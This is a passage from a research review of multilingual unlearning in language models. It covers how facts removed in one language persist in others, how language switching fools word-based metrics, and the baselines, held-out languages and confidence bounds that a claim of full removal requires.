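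Most unlearning methods failed this test even in English. In Llama 3, FLAT came close in English, with a p-value of 0.08, but after the same unlearning its p-value in Spanish was about 10⁻¹². The researchers' own method, which finds and removes the part of the weights that encodes the facts, passed in English (0.26), Spanish (0.20) and romanized Hindi (0.17), but failed in Hindi's native script (0.04). Translation quality is unlikely to explain the difference between the two scripts, because bilingual reviewers accepted 96.5% of the native-script examples and 94.3% of the romanized ones (Lizzo and Heck, 2026, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*).

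Passing the test is weak evidence of removal. A p-value of 0.17 means only that there was no clear difference in this amount of data, and the same model might fail if tested on more questions.

Lizzo and Heck also separated the weights that encode the facts into a part common to all the languages and a remainder for each one. Removing the common part made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing one language's remainder made it forget them almost only in that language. This supports the hypothesis of a shared part plus language-specific parts, at least for facts. Testing only in the edited language is therefore inadequate, because the model fails to answer in that language whichever part the developer removed.

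In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can control which languages a model forgets a fact in. They taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about real events from after its release, in ten languages including Swahili, Bengali and Thai. They then tried to make the model forget some facts in every language and others in only one. Six unlearning methods failed at both. Facts that should have disappeared everywhere remained in some languages, and forgetting that should have stayed in one language spread to others. We would expect both failures if languages share only part of the mechanism.

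They also paired each forgotten topic, such as Hurricane Helene, with a similar one that the model should keep, such as Hurricane Milton. Some models kept nearly all of their general ability but lost much of what they knew about the similar topic. A stable exam score therefore doesn't show that an edit removed only its target.

### Facts that survive in another language

An average score for each language may not show whether a model has lost the same facts in every language. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) track each fact separately. They take the facts that the model no longer outputs in language A and measure the share that it still outputs in language B. The Knowledge Persistence Score averages this share over all the comparison languages, so 0 is the best result.

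Researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then used negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method, in the same languages to remove the facts about 3% of the people. On average, the model still gave 44% of the facts missing in Hebrew when asked in another of the eight languages. For English the figure was 17%, so a fact missing in English was more likely to be missing in the other languages too. Some of this difference may come from the model's weaker Hebrew, because every wrong answer counts as forgetting, regardless of its cause.

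The average over all eight languages was 0.37, but an attacker needs only one language that works. If the same 37% of facts survived in all seven other languages, asking in all of them would recover 37%. If each fact survived in each language independently, it would recover 1 − 0.63⁷, or 96%. The true figure depends on how much the surviving facts overlap between languages, which can't be determined from the average.

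The average score was only 0.12 in Spanish and Afrikaans, which the researchers used for neither teaching nor unlearning. This doesn't necessarily mean the facts were removed more thoroughly, because the model had never seen them in either language and may have known fewer of them there to begin with.

The same group's benchmark, *μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), makes this easier to check because it reports accuracy before and after unlearning. In one setting, the models learned the facts in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, and the researchers also tested them in Spanish, Latvian, Chinese and Urdu. The table shows the share of facts the models gave before and after the researchers used LingTea, a method designed for multilingual unlearning, to remove the facts about 3% of the people.

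| Model | Four training languages | Four held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% / 92% | 80% / 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% / 35% | 41% / 16% |

Qwen lost 65% of its correct answers in the training languages and 61% in the held-out ones, so the forgetting carried over almost fully. Gemma lost little in either group. LingTea still did better than three general methods in 72 of 84 comparisons in held-out languages.

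Qwen's scores may also have dropped too far. Hwang and colleagues measured how familiar the forgotten answers were to the model, on a scale where 0 matches a model that never learned them. In the held-out languages, Qwen scored −60 before unlearning and +75 after it. The forgotten facts had become less familiar than facts the model had never seen, and that difference could reveal what the developer had removed.

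### Answers in the wrong language

Unlearning only in English can also make a model answer in another language. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, taught Qwen2 7B facts about 40 invented people in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, then used gradient-based unlearning in English. Afterwards, the model answered nearly every question in Chinese. Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned a similar set in English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai, answered English questions in Spanish.

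The researchers suggest that the training lowers the probability of English words, so a multilingual model can meet the training objective by giving the same answer in another language. Llama 2, which is much weaker in other languages, rarely switched languages. Unlearning in all five languages almost eliminated the problem in both Qwen2 and Llama 3.1.

The switch can make a failed edit look perfect. Qwen2 scored zero in every language except Chinese on the facts it was supposed to forget, when the measures compared the wording of its answers with the expected text. But a judge that compared meaning found that it still gave 50% of those facts, averaged over the five languages. The word-based scores were also close to zero for facts the model was supposed to keep, although the judge found that it gave 92% of them.

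The 50% needs a correction for guessing, because two of the seven questions about each person have three possible answers and one has only two. Picking at random from the possible answers to each question would get about 20% right. If the model guesses this way whenever it has lost a fact, it retains (0.50 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 38%, of the facts. The sample is also tiny, since the reported scores are all consistent with a forget set of 14 questions.

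Sometimes a model switches languages only for the key word. In one example from *μ²-Bench*, the model answered an English question in English but wrote "lobos", the Spanish word for wolves. A test that searches for the expected English word would count this fact as forgotten.

### What a claim of full removal needs

A claim that something is gone in all languages needs tests in languages the developer did not use for the edit. These languages should cover several scripts, because script strongly affected how far forgetting spread. The developer should choose them in advance and not test them until the end, because changing the edit in response to a failure in a held-out language turns it into a training language.

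Native speakers should write some of the prompts, because translations can miss failures that local wording exposes. The test should also cover romanized text, sentences that mix languages, and questions in one language that ask for an answer in another. The judge has to assess the meaning of each answer, whatever its language.

The test needs two baselines. The model's score before the edit shows how much there was to remove in each language, and the score of a model that never learned the target shows how often the right answer appears by chance. If the removal or the recovery uses a direction, the developer should repeat it with random directions and with directions for unrelated contrasts. Xiang and colleagues found that random steering restored a little knowledge, so only the gain beyond that counts as evidence for their direction.

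The last requirement is a serious attempt to recover what was removed. Lizzo and Heck propose three levels of testing: asking the original questions, changing their wording, language or script, and trying to recover the information by deliberate attack or retraining. They note that no amount of testing can certify deletion. A failed attempt shows only that the methods tried did not work.

The table shows how far the unlearning studies meet some of these requirements. None of them used questions that native speakers wrote from scratch.

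| Study | Languages or scripts outside the edit | Baseline that never learned the facts | Attempt at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Up to 4 | For activations only | Yes |
| Lizzo and Heck | Up to 6 | Yes | No |
| Hwang and colleagues, *Knowledge Beyond Language* | 2 | No | No |
| Hwang and colleagues, *μ²-Bench* | 4 | Yes | No |
| Shao and colleagues | 9 | For facts to forget in every language | No |
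| Hwang and colleagues, *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* | 4 | No | No |

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a developer edits a model to remove a behavior, runs 572 test prompts in one language and never sees the behavior. (This is the number of harmful requests that Wang and colleagues used.) If the behavior really occurs at a rate p, the chance of seeing it in none of the prompts is (1 − p)⁵⁷². This chance is 5% when

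p = 1 − 0.05^(1/572) = 0.0052

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.5% in that language.

Now suppose that the developer gets the same clean result in 14 languages and wants to report a bound for each. Every bound made this way has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong bound among the 14 could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by 14, which allows each language an error of 0.36%:

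p = 1 − (0.05/14)^(1/572) = 0.0098

All 14 bounds then hold at the same time with at least 95% confidence, but each is about 1% instead of 0.5%. Lowering them back to 0.5% would take about 1,080 prompts per language.

Both figures hold only if the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter and the judge detects every occurrence of the behavior. If the behavior is refusal and the judge detects only 44% of cases, as in one of the government institutes' Japanese tests, the bound for a single language rises from 0.5% to about 1.2%.

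Finding no occurrences after the edit is also weak evidence that it worked if the behavior was rare before. If the behavior originally appeared in 0.3% of responses, 572 prompts would produce no occurrences 18% of the time even if the edit had done nothing.

Neither bound applies to a fifteenth language. To generalize, the developer would have to treat the 14 languages as a sample. If they were a random draw from a large set of languages and all passed, the share of languages in that set that would fail the same test could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or 19%. To bring this down to 5%, 59 languages would all have to pass. Developers usually test the languages for which they can find data and translators. Models tend to handle those languages best, so the failure rate among the rest could be higher than this calculation implies.
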